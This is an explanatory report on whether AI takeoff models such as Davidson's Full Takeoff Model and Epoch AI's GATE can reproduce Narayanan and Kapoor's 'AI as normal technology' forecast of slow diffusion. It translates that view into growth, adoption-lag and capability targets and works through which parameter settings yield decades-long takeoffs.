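# Can takeoff models reproduce the "AI as normal technology" forecast? Slow diffusion as parameter settings

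## The slow-diffusion view and the models it is to be tested in

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence will change the economy and society as electricity and the internet did, deeply but over decades. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set it out in April 2025. They argue that the technology itself may improve quickly, but that people, firms and public bodies take a long time to put a new technology to use. Economists call the spread of a technology into use "diffusion", so this report calls the position the "slow-diffusion view".

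Other researchers have built takeoff models, which are sets of equations that project how fast AI goes from partial to full automation of human work and how this affects economic output. Two prominent ones are Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025. They usually project much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Anyone can change the inputs to either model on a website and rerun it, so a practical way to find out how deep the disagreement goes is to try to make the models produce the slow forecast.

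### Invention, innovation and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put the transformative effects of AI "on the timescale of decades". They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They adapt an older theory of how new technologies spread and divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention is the discovery of new methods, such as a better way to train a model. Innovation turns a method into a product that does a particular job. Diffusion begins when individuals and firms adopt the product, and it continues as organisations, laws and norms adapt to it.

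Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a talk on the essay, gives each step an example, a measure and some speed limits:

| Step | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding of researchers into the same approaches |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The "last mile" from model to product; capability without reliability |
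| Diffusion, early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion, adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limits differ in kind, so speeding up the first step does little for the later ones. A language model can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A law firm needs a tool that is right often enough to rely on, and building one is separate work. The firm then has to change how it operates, and most of the delay in adopting earlier technologies came at this step. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830 because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy. To benefit from electricity, factory owners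 had to rebuild their production lines.

Whether AI will follow these precedents is in dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant one difference. An AI company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of users almost at once, which no maker of electric motors could do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reply that deployment is not diffusion, and that instant deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They point to the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after the release, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They also mention that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The example therefore shows that access and use differ, but it is weak evidence that the gap takes decades to close.

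Later stages of the chain also influence earlier ones. Narayanan's slides present adoption as a limit on the speed of innovation, because developers have already taken what they could from the internet and AI must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts this feedback between research and real-world use with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

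The forecast does not depend on AI research stalling. In the guide, the authors expect slow impacts "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and they tell readers not to change their minds about the thesis after either a disappointing release or a breakthrough. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). This exception matters here because AI that speeds up AI research is one of the main mechanisms in Davidson's model.

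### Two takeoff models

Both models start from computation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). A better algorithm can train an AI system to the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the number of operations by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives an example in which one operation with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^25 operations in 2025 would then count as 10^26 effective operations in 2020 terms. That factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM.

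The modellers then suppose that some amount of effective compute, called the training requirement, would be enough to train AI that can do every task in the model. AI begins to automate a substantial share of tasks at some lower amount, and the distance between the two amounts is the effective FLOP gap. If the gap is four OOMs, full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating that substantial share.

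Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) in June 2023 while at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Epoch AI wrote the code and built a website where users can enter their own values, which it announced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The inputs include the training requirement, the effective FLOP gap, the growth of spending on chips and research, and the returns to that research. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and uses it to determine the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or does with the brain. The model then adds AI's work to people's, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms, and uses the result to set the starting point for the next step. The outputs are paths for hardware, software, training budgets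 and GDP, along with the takeoff time, which is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The median takeoff time is about three years.

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, followed in March 2025. Epoch AI credits Ege Erdil with starting the project and Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and several colleagues with developing it. *GATE* (2025) describes a model with three linked parts. The first converts investment into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into the share of all labour tasks, including physical work, that AI can do, and the third combines people, AI and capital to produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical planner makes every investment decision to maximise the value of consumption over time. Users can set the training requirement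 and the gap, as in the FTM, along with others such as the planner's patience and the extra cost of expanding chip supply quickly. The model then produces paths for output, consumption, investment and automation. Epoch AI describes these paths as conditional on the assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and trusts the broad patterns more than the figures.

### From what AI can do to what the economy produces

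The automatable share is the fraction of tasks, weighted by value, that AI can do at a given time. The adopted share is the fraction that AI does in practice. The two can be far apart. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The adopted share as defined here was presumably even lower, because using a chatbot for an hour doesn't mean handing over an hour of work to it. The adoption delay is the time between AI being able to do a task and organisations using it for that task.

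Davidson's takeoff time concerns the automatable share. In his sense, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could make them within one year if they prioritised them. The measure does not depend on whether any organisation actually prioritises them.

Even AI in full use does not raise output without limit, because tasks bottleneck each other. In Davidson's example, AI takes over half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labour and output doubles. Running more AI on the automated half raises output further, but only up to a ceiling, since more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. On Davidson's best guess, the ceiling is eight times the original output, however many copies of the AI are running. The ceiling depends on the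 substitution parameter, ρ (rho), which measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. The more negative ρ is, the stronger the bottleneck. Davidson's guess is −0.5; at −2, his formula would put the ceiling in the same example at a little under three times the original output.

Each improvement in AI algorithms takes more research than the last. Davidson estimates that each doubling of total spending to date on AI software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. If the total so far is $10 billion, the next three gains of that size cost $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion. Economists call this "fishing out" because the easiest discoveries are made first. It works against the feedback from AI to AI research, since AI that contributes more research effort also uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

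### Changing a number and changing the model

A parameter is a number the user can change without changing the model's equations. The model's structure is the set of quantities it contains and the equations that link them.

The FTM includes a delay between hardware research and the production of leading chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade their factories or build new ones. A user can change this delay from 1 year to 20 by changing a parameter, but there is no parameter for the delay between AI being able to do office work and offices using it. Davidson lists the lack of a lag between developing AI and deploying it among the limitations of his framework. To include one, someone would have to add an adoption delay to the equations and decide whether it holds back only output in the wider economy or also the use of AI in AI research.

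The one year in Davidson's definition of "readily" is used to decide which tasks count as automatable. It is not the missing delay, though it can look like it. If organisations had 20 years to adjust instead of one, more tasks would count as automatable at any given level of capability, and the milestones would come earlier.

Epoch AI makes the same distinction when it divides GATE's limitations into uncertain parameters and structural simplifications. Trying many values can show how much the uncertain parameters matter, but it cannot fully address the simplifications. One simplification Epoch AI lists is that GATE omits regulation that could restrict the automation of certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges.

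The line between changing a parameter and changing the model's structure is blurry, though. A model without an adoption delay gives the same results as one with a delay of zero, so a defender of the FTM could describe the missing delay as a parameter set to zero. That works for a single delay, but it is much less convincing where the slow-diffusion view makes one quantity depend on another, as when slow adoption holds back invention, because the modeller would have to add a link between the quantities as well as a value.

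### What would count as success

The two questions are whether a user can get the slow forecast from these models by changing only the inputs and, if not, what is missing. Answering them requires a standard, because it is easy to get slow automation from a takeoff model. If the training requirement is set high enough, AI automates almost nothing for a century.

The run with the huge training requirement would match Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline of decades or longer, but for a different reason. They expect transformation to be slow because use lags behind ability, while in that run ability itself lags. A successful run must therefore also keep the adopted share far behind the automatable share, which can climb quickly.

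The values must also be defensible. Davidson considers an effective FLOP gap of about one to eight OOMs plausible, so we would learn little about the world from a slow forecast that needed a gap of twenty. Values that are each defensible can still be unlikely in combination. When Davidson drew the inputs at random from the ranges he thought reasonable, the slowest 1% of runs had takeoffs of 28 years or more. Takeoffs that long are at the far edge of his distribution, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are describing a timescale of decades as what they take to be the median. The FTM also has no adoption delay, so those runs are slow for reasons other than the slow diffusion Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

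If an attempt gets the outcome and the route right and fails only because the values look extreme, the two camps disagree about numbers, and better measurement could in principle bring them closer. If no values produce the right route, the equations leave out something the slow-diffusion view relies on. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably expect the second result, because they doubt that their view and the fast scenarios have a coherent middle ground.

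## Turning the slow-diffusion view into numbers a model can hit

Checking a model run against the slow forecast requires numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor have published few. The *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. When the team presses them about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI affects society, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". Any figure for 2045 is therefore someone else's interpretation of their view.

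Anyone translating the slow-diffusion view into numbers has to decide whether each of its claims is about a model's inputs or its outputs. Growth and the pace of automation are outputs, so a claim about either can serve as a target. The returns to research and the strength of bottlenecks are inputs, so a claim about either can justify a setting but can't be used to test the result, because the user chose the value.

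### Which claims are targets and which are settings

Narayanan and Kapoor state their view of growth most clearly in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article they wrote with the *AI 2027* team in November 2025. It describes Narayanan and Kapoor as expecting gradual, year-on-year improvement, like that from electricity or the internet, with no radical break. They give no growth rate, but they do expect the effects to be large eventually. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. A model run in which AI adds almost nothing to output for a century would therefore contradict their view as much as one with explosive growth.

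They have said more about how long wide use will take. They write in the original essay, in a passage quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, that in safety-critical areas "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation". Narayanan's slides contain a broader prediction, that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work. He compares this to the internet, which took a few decades to mediate most knowledge work and had only small effects on productivity. But "mediate" is a weaker word than "do", so a modeller can't infer from the prediction when the adopted share will pass any particular level.

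Several other claims should also be treated as inputs. The guide suggests that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms, and that more fundamental problems remain than its authors had realised. In the FTM, a user could express this by lowering the returns to software research. The guide also observes that the parts of a workflow that AI takes over are seldom the bottlenecks, since earlier technologies have already captured much of the available gain, which supports a more negative ρ. A user who shares its authors' doubts about benchmarks such as the bar exam could raise the training requirement or widen the effective FLOP gap.

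Some of their evidence could support either a long adoption delay or a lower automatable share. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. *Lab vs. Life* quotes the essay's use of this example to explain why diffusion is slow. A modeller who goes by the validation results would say that AI could already do the task but hospitals were slow to adopt it, and would set a long delay. One who goes by the hospital results would say that AI could not yet do the task, and would lower the automatable share. Both choices slow the economy down, so growth figures alone may not show which one a user made. The second reading seems better for this tool, since organisational change would not have made it find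 the cases it missed.

A few claims are neither inputs nor outputs, such as the advice that people should stay in control of AI, or Narayanan's suspicion that jobs are more than bundles of tasks.

### What the two camps agreed on in 2025

The joint article in Asterisk grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where several of the authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Much of the article depends on the concept of "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

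All five named forecasters (Narayanan and Kapoor on one side, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen on the other) thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They would not have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did when they wrote, with people still employed to do most things. They also thought AI would not yet be able to discover new science independently, which already looks too cautious for mathematics.

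They also agreed on how AI progress and adoption work before strong AGI. When AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. Industries hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build workflows around them.

A model run in which the world of early 2029 still looks familiar fits both camps' forecasts, so it can't count as a success for the slow-diffusion view in particular. The targets have to concern later years, but Narayanan and Kapoor prefer not to give scenarios for those years.

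The disagreements begin after that. At the time of the article, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date. The three thought that the failures on mundane tasks would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer. If AI companies automate their own research, the three expected a rapid gain in capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to limit it.

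Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which is the most specific number from the slow side. In a takeoff model, this means that the automatable share stays below 100% until at least 2075. This is a loose constraint, because "many jobs" could be a large or small part of the economy. AI might be able to do 90% of tasks by value while people remained better at hundreds of occupations. The same article reports that they expect AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, in the same sense that machines have automated most physical work.

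The 50-year prediction in "AI as Normal Technology" is about what AI can do, but the paper's main argument is about how people use it. If AI can't do many jobs until 2075, part of the slowness comes from limited capability. A possible reply is that the two are not separate, because the paper treats AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment and argues that building it requires feedback from real use. In that case, slow adoption would cause the automatable share to rise slowly.

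Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. Full automation of cognitive tasks in the FTM comes close to their definition of strong AGI. A run that reached full automation in 2032 but still showed low growth in 2045, because organisations were slow to deploy it, would be a stronger version of the slow-diffusion view than the one they defend.

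### Acemoglu's estimate and other stand-ins

With so few figures available, a modeller can borrow one from someone who has published more. Modellers usually choose an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He shows every step, so a reader can see which assumption makes his estimate small.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up to gains for the whole. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, overall productivity rises by approximately the share of those tasks in the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. He takes about 20% of US tasks to be exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves about 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves an average of 27% of labour costs on these tasks, or about 14.4%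 of total costs once he allows for the other things that firms pay for. The calculation is then:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it, therefore rises by about 0.66% over the decade. He lowers this to less than 0.53% because the early studies of AI's benefits looked at tasks that are easy to learn, and later gains will have to come from harder ones. He estimates that GDP rises by around 1% over ten years, or about 1.5% if AI sets off an investment boom.

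A user could try to match these figures in GATE or the FTM, but they are a poor substitute for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast because they cover only ten years, and the forecast is mostly about the decades after that. If the same 1% per decade continued for 50 years, AI would add about 5% to output, far less than the industrial revolution did. The guide says its authors' expectations for AI's effect on labour seem to be at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who work on the question; Acemoglu is near the other end.

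His premises also differ from theirs. He works from existing estimates of which tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on them, so his estimate is small partly because he assumes modest AI abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if those abilities grow quickly. The 23% also comes from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI from the language models behind most of the recent forecasts, and it concerns whether automation is profitable, not how long a firm takes to reorganise once it is.

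The multiplication works well for savings as small as Acemoglu's but is unreliable for large ones. In Davidson's example of AI taking over half of all tasks, multiplying gives a saving of at most 50%, so the same resources could produce at most twice as much, rather than eight times as much. Davidson's formula gives a doubling only if ρ is so negative that extra output from the automated half is worth nothing unless the other half also produces more. A user who tuned a takeoff model to keep matching Acemoglu's method as automation spread would be assuming the strictest possible bottleneck, probably without noticing.

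Acemoglu's figure seems too low to stand in for their view. Narayanan's slides cite a gain in US labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points from generative AI as people were using it in 2024. The upper part of that range is already comparable to Acemoglu's total for a decade, although his figure measures total factor productivity rather than labour productivity.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) is a newer stand-in with a longer horizon. It draws on Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, which holds that the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a complicated process limits the speed of the whole. In the article's thought experiment, AI makes all software free. By a rough estimate from Davidson's formula, if software were 2% of all tasks and AI supplied it without limit, output would rise by about 6% with ρ at −0.5 and by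 about 3% with ρ at −2.

This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale, and they accept that bottlenecks matter. But the argument would hold even if every firm adopted each new AI system the day it was released. A user who matched it by making ρ very negative could get modest growth for twenty years with no adoption delay, so the run would fail the test that the adopted share must stay far behind the automatable share.

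Surveys of AI use mislead in the other direction. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI in the United States at 62% in May 2026, so a target of majority use among people would already have been met. Similarly, a survey that the guide cites found that most doctors used AI, although only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. A useful target has to count the consequential tasks that AI does rather than the people who have tried it.

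### The targets

The growth target is a ceiling of 5% a year on world output until 2045. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, and by a little under 5% a year in the postwar boom from 1950 to 1973. A 5% ceiling therefore allows AI to bring back the fastest sustained growth on record, which seems generous enough for a technology like electricity. The world economy would be 1.8 times as large in 2045 as in 2025 at 3% a year and about 2.7 times as large at 5%, so AI could make it nearly 50% larger than it would otherwise have been without exceeding the ceiling. A ceiling of 4% or 6% would be equally defensible, and the takeoffs that the models usually produce would exceed any of the three.

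The adoption target sets a minimum time between when AI can do half of consequential work and when it does half of it. "Decades" is plural, so the minimum is 20 years. If the automatable share passes 50% in 2030, the adopted share must not pass 50% before 2050. But it should eventually pass 50%, because otherwise a run in which nobody ever used AI would qualify.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about a lag of decades in safety-critical areas, and their Knight First Amendment Institute essay analyses highly consequential tasks separately from the rest. Neither takeoff model makes that separation. Imposing the lag on every task will make adoption slower than they probably expect, since they have no similar reason to think people will take decades to let AI summarise their emails. Their lag also starts with innovation, when there is a product to adopt, while the target starts earlier, when AI becomes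 able to do the task. Twenty years is therefore a lenient minimum for safety-critical work but a strict one for everything else.

Kapoor and colleagues also hope to shorten the lag. They note that clinical trials could delay new medicines for years even if AI made drug discovery much faster, and they use this example to ask how trials could become faster and more efficient. A run with a fixed 20-year delay can represent only a world in which such reforms achieve little.

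The capability target is the condition already set for a successful run, that use must lag behind ability. "AI as Normal Technology" explicitly supports this condition, and Narayanan argued in his keynote that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition doesn't require the automatable share to reach 100%, a result that would contradict the paper's prediction about the next 50 years.

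The table lists the targets in a form that a user can check. The numbers are this reference's own translation of the slow-diffusion view, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not endorsed them.

| Target | What a run has to show | What the authors have endorsed | What this reference infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth ceiling | World output grows by no more than 5% a year to 2045 | Gradual improvement, as with electricity or the internet | The 5% and the date |
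| Adoption lag | In consequential work, the adopted share passes 50% at least 20 years after the automatable share does | A lag of decades in safety-critical areas | The 50% mark, the 20 years and the extension to other consequential work |
| No ceiling on capability | The automatable share can rise quickly, and no cap on AI's abilities produces the slow result | Slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly | The use of the automatable share as the measure |

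## Slow settings in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) can produce a takeoff that lasts for decades. Takeoff time is roughly the effective FLOP gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, so a user can lengthen takeoff by widening the gap, slowing the growth, or both.

### Distance and speed

Davidson took his training requirement from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's report, which uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. His median is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. With his best-guess gap of four OOMs, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks needs 10^32 FLOP. In the model, the gap alone determines the rest of the curve. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of Davidson's study, explains that each further OOM unlocks more tasks than the one before, and that the distance from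 about 1% of tasks to 20% is half the distance from 20% to 100%. On the best guess, AI that can do about 1% of cognitive tasks therefore needs 10^30 FLOP.

Effective compute is a product of three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

With continuous growth rates, the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. The speed is therefore the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and spending.

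Davidson expects spending on AI to grow faster after "wake up", the point at which investors and governments recognise how much AI is worth. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, by his estimates, human investment alone doubles software efficiency about every 2.2 years, and FLOP per dollar and world spending on chips each double about every three years. At these rates, effective compute slightly more than doubles each year. He expects hardware progress to speed up as research spending accumulates, and puts total growth in effective compute at about 0.4 OOMs a year, a factor of 2.5.

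Growth is faster at first, about 0.7 OOMs a year, because developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. That share soon reaches a limit. Over a gap of four OOMs, the average speed comes to about 0.5 OOMs a year:

4 OOMs ÷ 0.5 OOMs a year = 8 years

A user who wants a slower takeoff can choose a gap of eight OOMs, the top of the range that Davidson finds plausible, and suppose that the share of chips has already stopped rising when the takeoff begins:

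8 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year = 20 years

Davidson's slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* include a conservative case with the same gap and a speed of 0.5, which gives a takeoff of 16 years. So two defensible settings are enough for a takeoff of about two decades, provided that AI does not help improve AI.

### What happens when AI joins the work

Davidson describes the eight-year calculation as roughly how long takeoff would last if nobody deployed the AI and developers only used it for demonstrations. The FTM models human investment in more detail and adds some bottlenecks, which lengthens the best-guess estimate to about 12 years. When AI automates tasks as it becomes able to do them, takeoff lasts about 5 years.

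Automation speeds up all three sources of growth. AI's work in research raises software efficiency and FLOP per dollar. Its work in the wider economy raises output, and spending on training runs rises with output.

The effect is modest at the start of the gap and very large near the end. By Davidson's formula, automating 20% of research tasks multiplies research effort by between 1.25 and about 2, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. Automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and about 60. In a simplified version of the model in *Takeoff speeds report*, AI contributes more to hardware and software progress than growing human investment does once AI performs about 25% of the cognitive tasks in that research. The threshold for spending on chips is about 45%. Davidson expects both thresholds to be somewhat higher in the full model, where bottlenecks are stronger.

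He also assumes that AI research is easier to automate than the average job. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post from January 2023, he conservatively guesses that when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the general economy, it will also have automated 20% of the tasks in AI research, making progress about 1.3 times as fast. His somewhat aggressive guess is that it will have automated 40% of those research tasks, making progress about 1.8 times as fast.

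This feedback offsets much of the slowdown from the slow settings. Automation shortens the best-guess takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. If it shortened the 20-year takeoff by the same factor, that takeoff would last eight years. The factor could be larger or smaller for a wide gap, but a user who wants to keep a 20-year takeoff will probably have to weaken the feedback as well.

The 12-year run without automation is the closest the FTM comes to a world that never adopts AI. Capabilities cross the whole gap, while workforce growth and general technical progress keep output growing at about 3% a year, well under the 5% ceiling. Capabilities get far ahead of use, as the slow-diffusion view expects, but use never catches up, so the run misses the adoption target. It also assumes that AI isn't used in AI research, which is odd because AI researchers would have it first.

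### How often the model produces decades

Davidson gave each input a best guess, an aggressive value that makes takeoff faster, and a conservative value that makes it slower. He and Epoch AI then used Monte Carlo analysis, running the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random between the aggressive and conservative ones. They linked some inputs, so that a high training requirement tended to come with a wide gap and slower growth in investment. They redrew any combination that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy.

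The table shows the number of years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the general economy. The middle column comes from a rerun with a lower training requirement, and the last column gives Davidson's beliefs after he adjusted for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Main analysis (median requirement about 10^36) | Rerun (median requirement about 10^31) | Davidson's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
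| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |
| 99th | 28 | 20 | Not given |

The median of 2.9 years is lower than the best-guess run's 5 years because some draws have a training requirement too low to leave room for a four-OOM gap, and in some, AI research is much easier to automate than other work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's mathematical outline, reports a median of 3.6 years from another version of the analysis, so the median is not precise to a tenth of a year.

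A 20-year takeoff is between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the main analysis and at the 99th in the rerun. Davidson gives a takeoff of 20 years or more about one chance in ten, because his adjustments widen the distribution at both ends. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because capabilities might jump suddenly. He also makes takeoffs about 30% longer in general, to allow for delays in using AI in AI research, the time people need to change jobs, and tasks such as gathering data. He does not allow for a deliberate slowdown over safety.

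The main analysis and the rerun count only runs that reach full automation by 2100. In the main analysis, between a tenth and a fifth of runs do not. Including them would make slow outcomes more common, although some might never reach the 20% mark and so would have no takeoff to measure. Davidson also suspects that he linked the inputs too strongly, which exaggerates the extremes. The limits on the inputs have the opposite effect, because no run can use a value more conservative than his conservative one. The 99th percentile is therefore rough, but only a very large error would move a 20-year takeoff to the middle of the distribution.

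### Which inputs matter most

The public code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* includes a sensitivity analysis that varies one input at a time between its conservative and aggressive values while holding the others at their best guesses. The table lists the seven inputs that Davidson found most important for takeoff speed, in his order. All the values date from 2023. The last column gives only a direction where his summary and slides have no figure for the slow side.

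| Input | Best guess | Slow setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | 10^38 or more |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Penalty for working in parallel | Doubling research effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast | A smaller gain from each doubling |
| Returns to software research | Each doubling of total spending to date brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency | Fewer doublings |
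| Ease of automating AI research compared with other work | Somewhat easier | No easier |
| Bottlenecks in research from tasks AI can't do | Automating half the tasks at least doubles progress | Stronger bottlenecks, so less gain beyond the doubling |
| Letting AI think for longer instead of training it more | Cuts the training requirement by 1 to 3 OOMs | No cut |

The training requirement comes first because it affects both distance and speed. A low requirement rules out a wide gap, since AI in 2023 was plainly some way short of doing 20% of cognitive tasks. It also lets developers keep raising the share of the world's chips used in one training run during the takeoff. If the requirement is high, they will have raised that share as far as they can earlier. In the January post, Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years without assuming a requirement of at least 10^38,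 a hundred times his median.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence on the gap is thin. Differences in brain size and IQ among people suggest that a small increase in scale brings a large increase in ability, which points to a gap of about two OOMs. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five OOMs. If AI can learn the easier tasks from examples that take seconds but needs examples that take weeks for the harder ones, the gap is wider than five OOMs.

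History also offers some support for a wide gap. In chess, Go and draughts, AI took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of champions. Davidson answers that it passed through the range of professional players much faster, and that people are paid only for work in the professional range. His better argument for a wide gap is that, before AI, people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked on farms, by methods that brought them nowhere near automating the rest. If AI did the same to the tasks of 2020 over many decades, he writes, it might feel like "progress as normal". That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of the economy, though in Davidson's version it is AI's abilities that spread slowly across the tasks.

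If the training requirement stays the same, widening the gap brings full automation forward, because AI that can help with research arrives earlier. Davidson's model reaches full automation of cognitive tasks in 2044 with a requirement of 10^36 and a gap of four OOMs, and in 2050 with a requirement of 10^39 and a gap of six OOMs. He thinks delaying full automation beyond 2060 would probably take both a very high requirement and a narrow gap, although very poor returns to research could also delay it that long.

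This makes it hard to match Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will outperform AI in many jobs until at least 2075. If those jobs include cognitive ones, the model must produce a late date. A narrow gap helps to do that but also makes the takeoff fast once it begins, while a slow takeoff requires a wide gap. The user can get both a late date and a slow takeoff only by setting the training requirement very high or cutting the returns to research.

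AI progress since 2023 has made the best-guess training requirement harder to defend. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and according to Davidson's slides, effective compute had been growing by about one OOM a year. If it has kept up that pace, the largest runs are now at roughly 10^29. On the best-guess settings, AI at that level can readily do less than 1% of cognitive tasks, which looks too low given coding agents alone. A user could raise that figure by lowering the requirement, which would speed up the takeoff, as the rerun shows, or by widening the gap. With a requirement of 10^36 and a gap of six OOMs, AI can do 1% of tasks at 10^27 and 20% at 10^30. Present abilities are therefore clearer evidence against Davidson's original combination of settings than against a slow takeoff.

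### Ability without use

All of these results concern what AI could "readily" do, with at most a year of adjustment, not how people use it. Readily automating a share of tasks also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does them. But the takeoff time could be the same whether all firms adopted AI as soon as it could do their work or ignored it for another 30 years.

The definition includes some of the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If a firm would need five years to reorganise before AI could do a task, AI cannot readily do it. Yet this friction tends to make the FTM's takeoff faster. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* acknowledges that businesses typically take decades to rearrange work so that a machine can do part of a job. With only a year to adjust, they may get little from AI that can do a fifth of a job and much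 more from AI that can do all of it. AI then has to be nearly good enough for full automation before it can readily automate even 20% of tasks, so the gap is narrower. A user who expects workflows to change slowly, and who follows Davidson's reasoning in setting the gap, will therefore get a faster takeoff.

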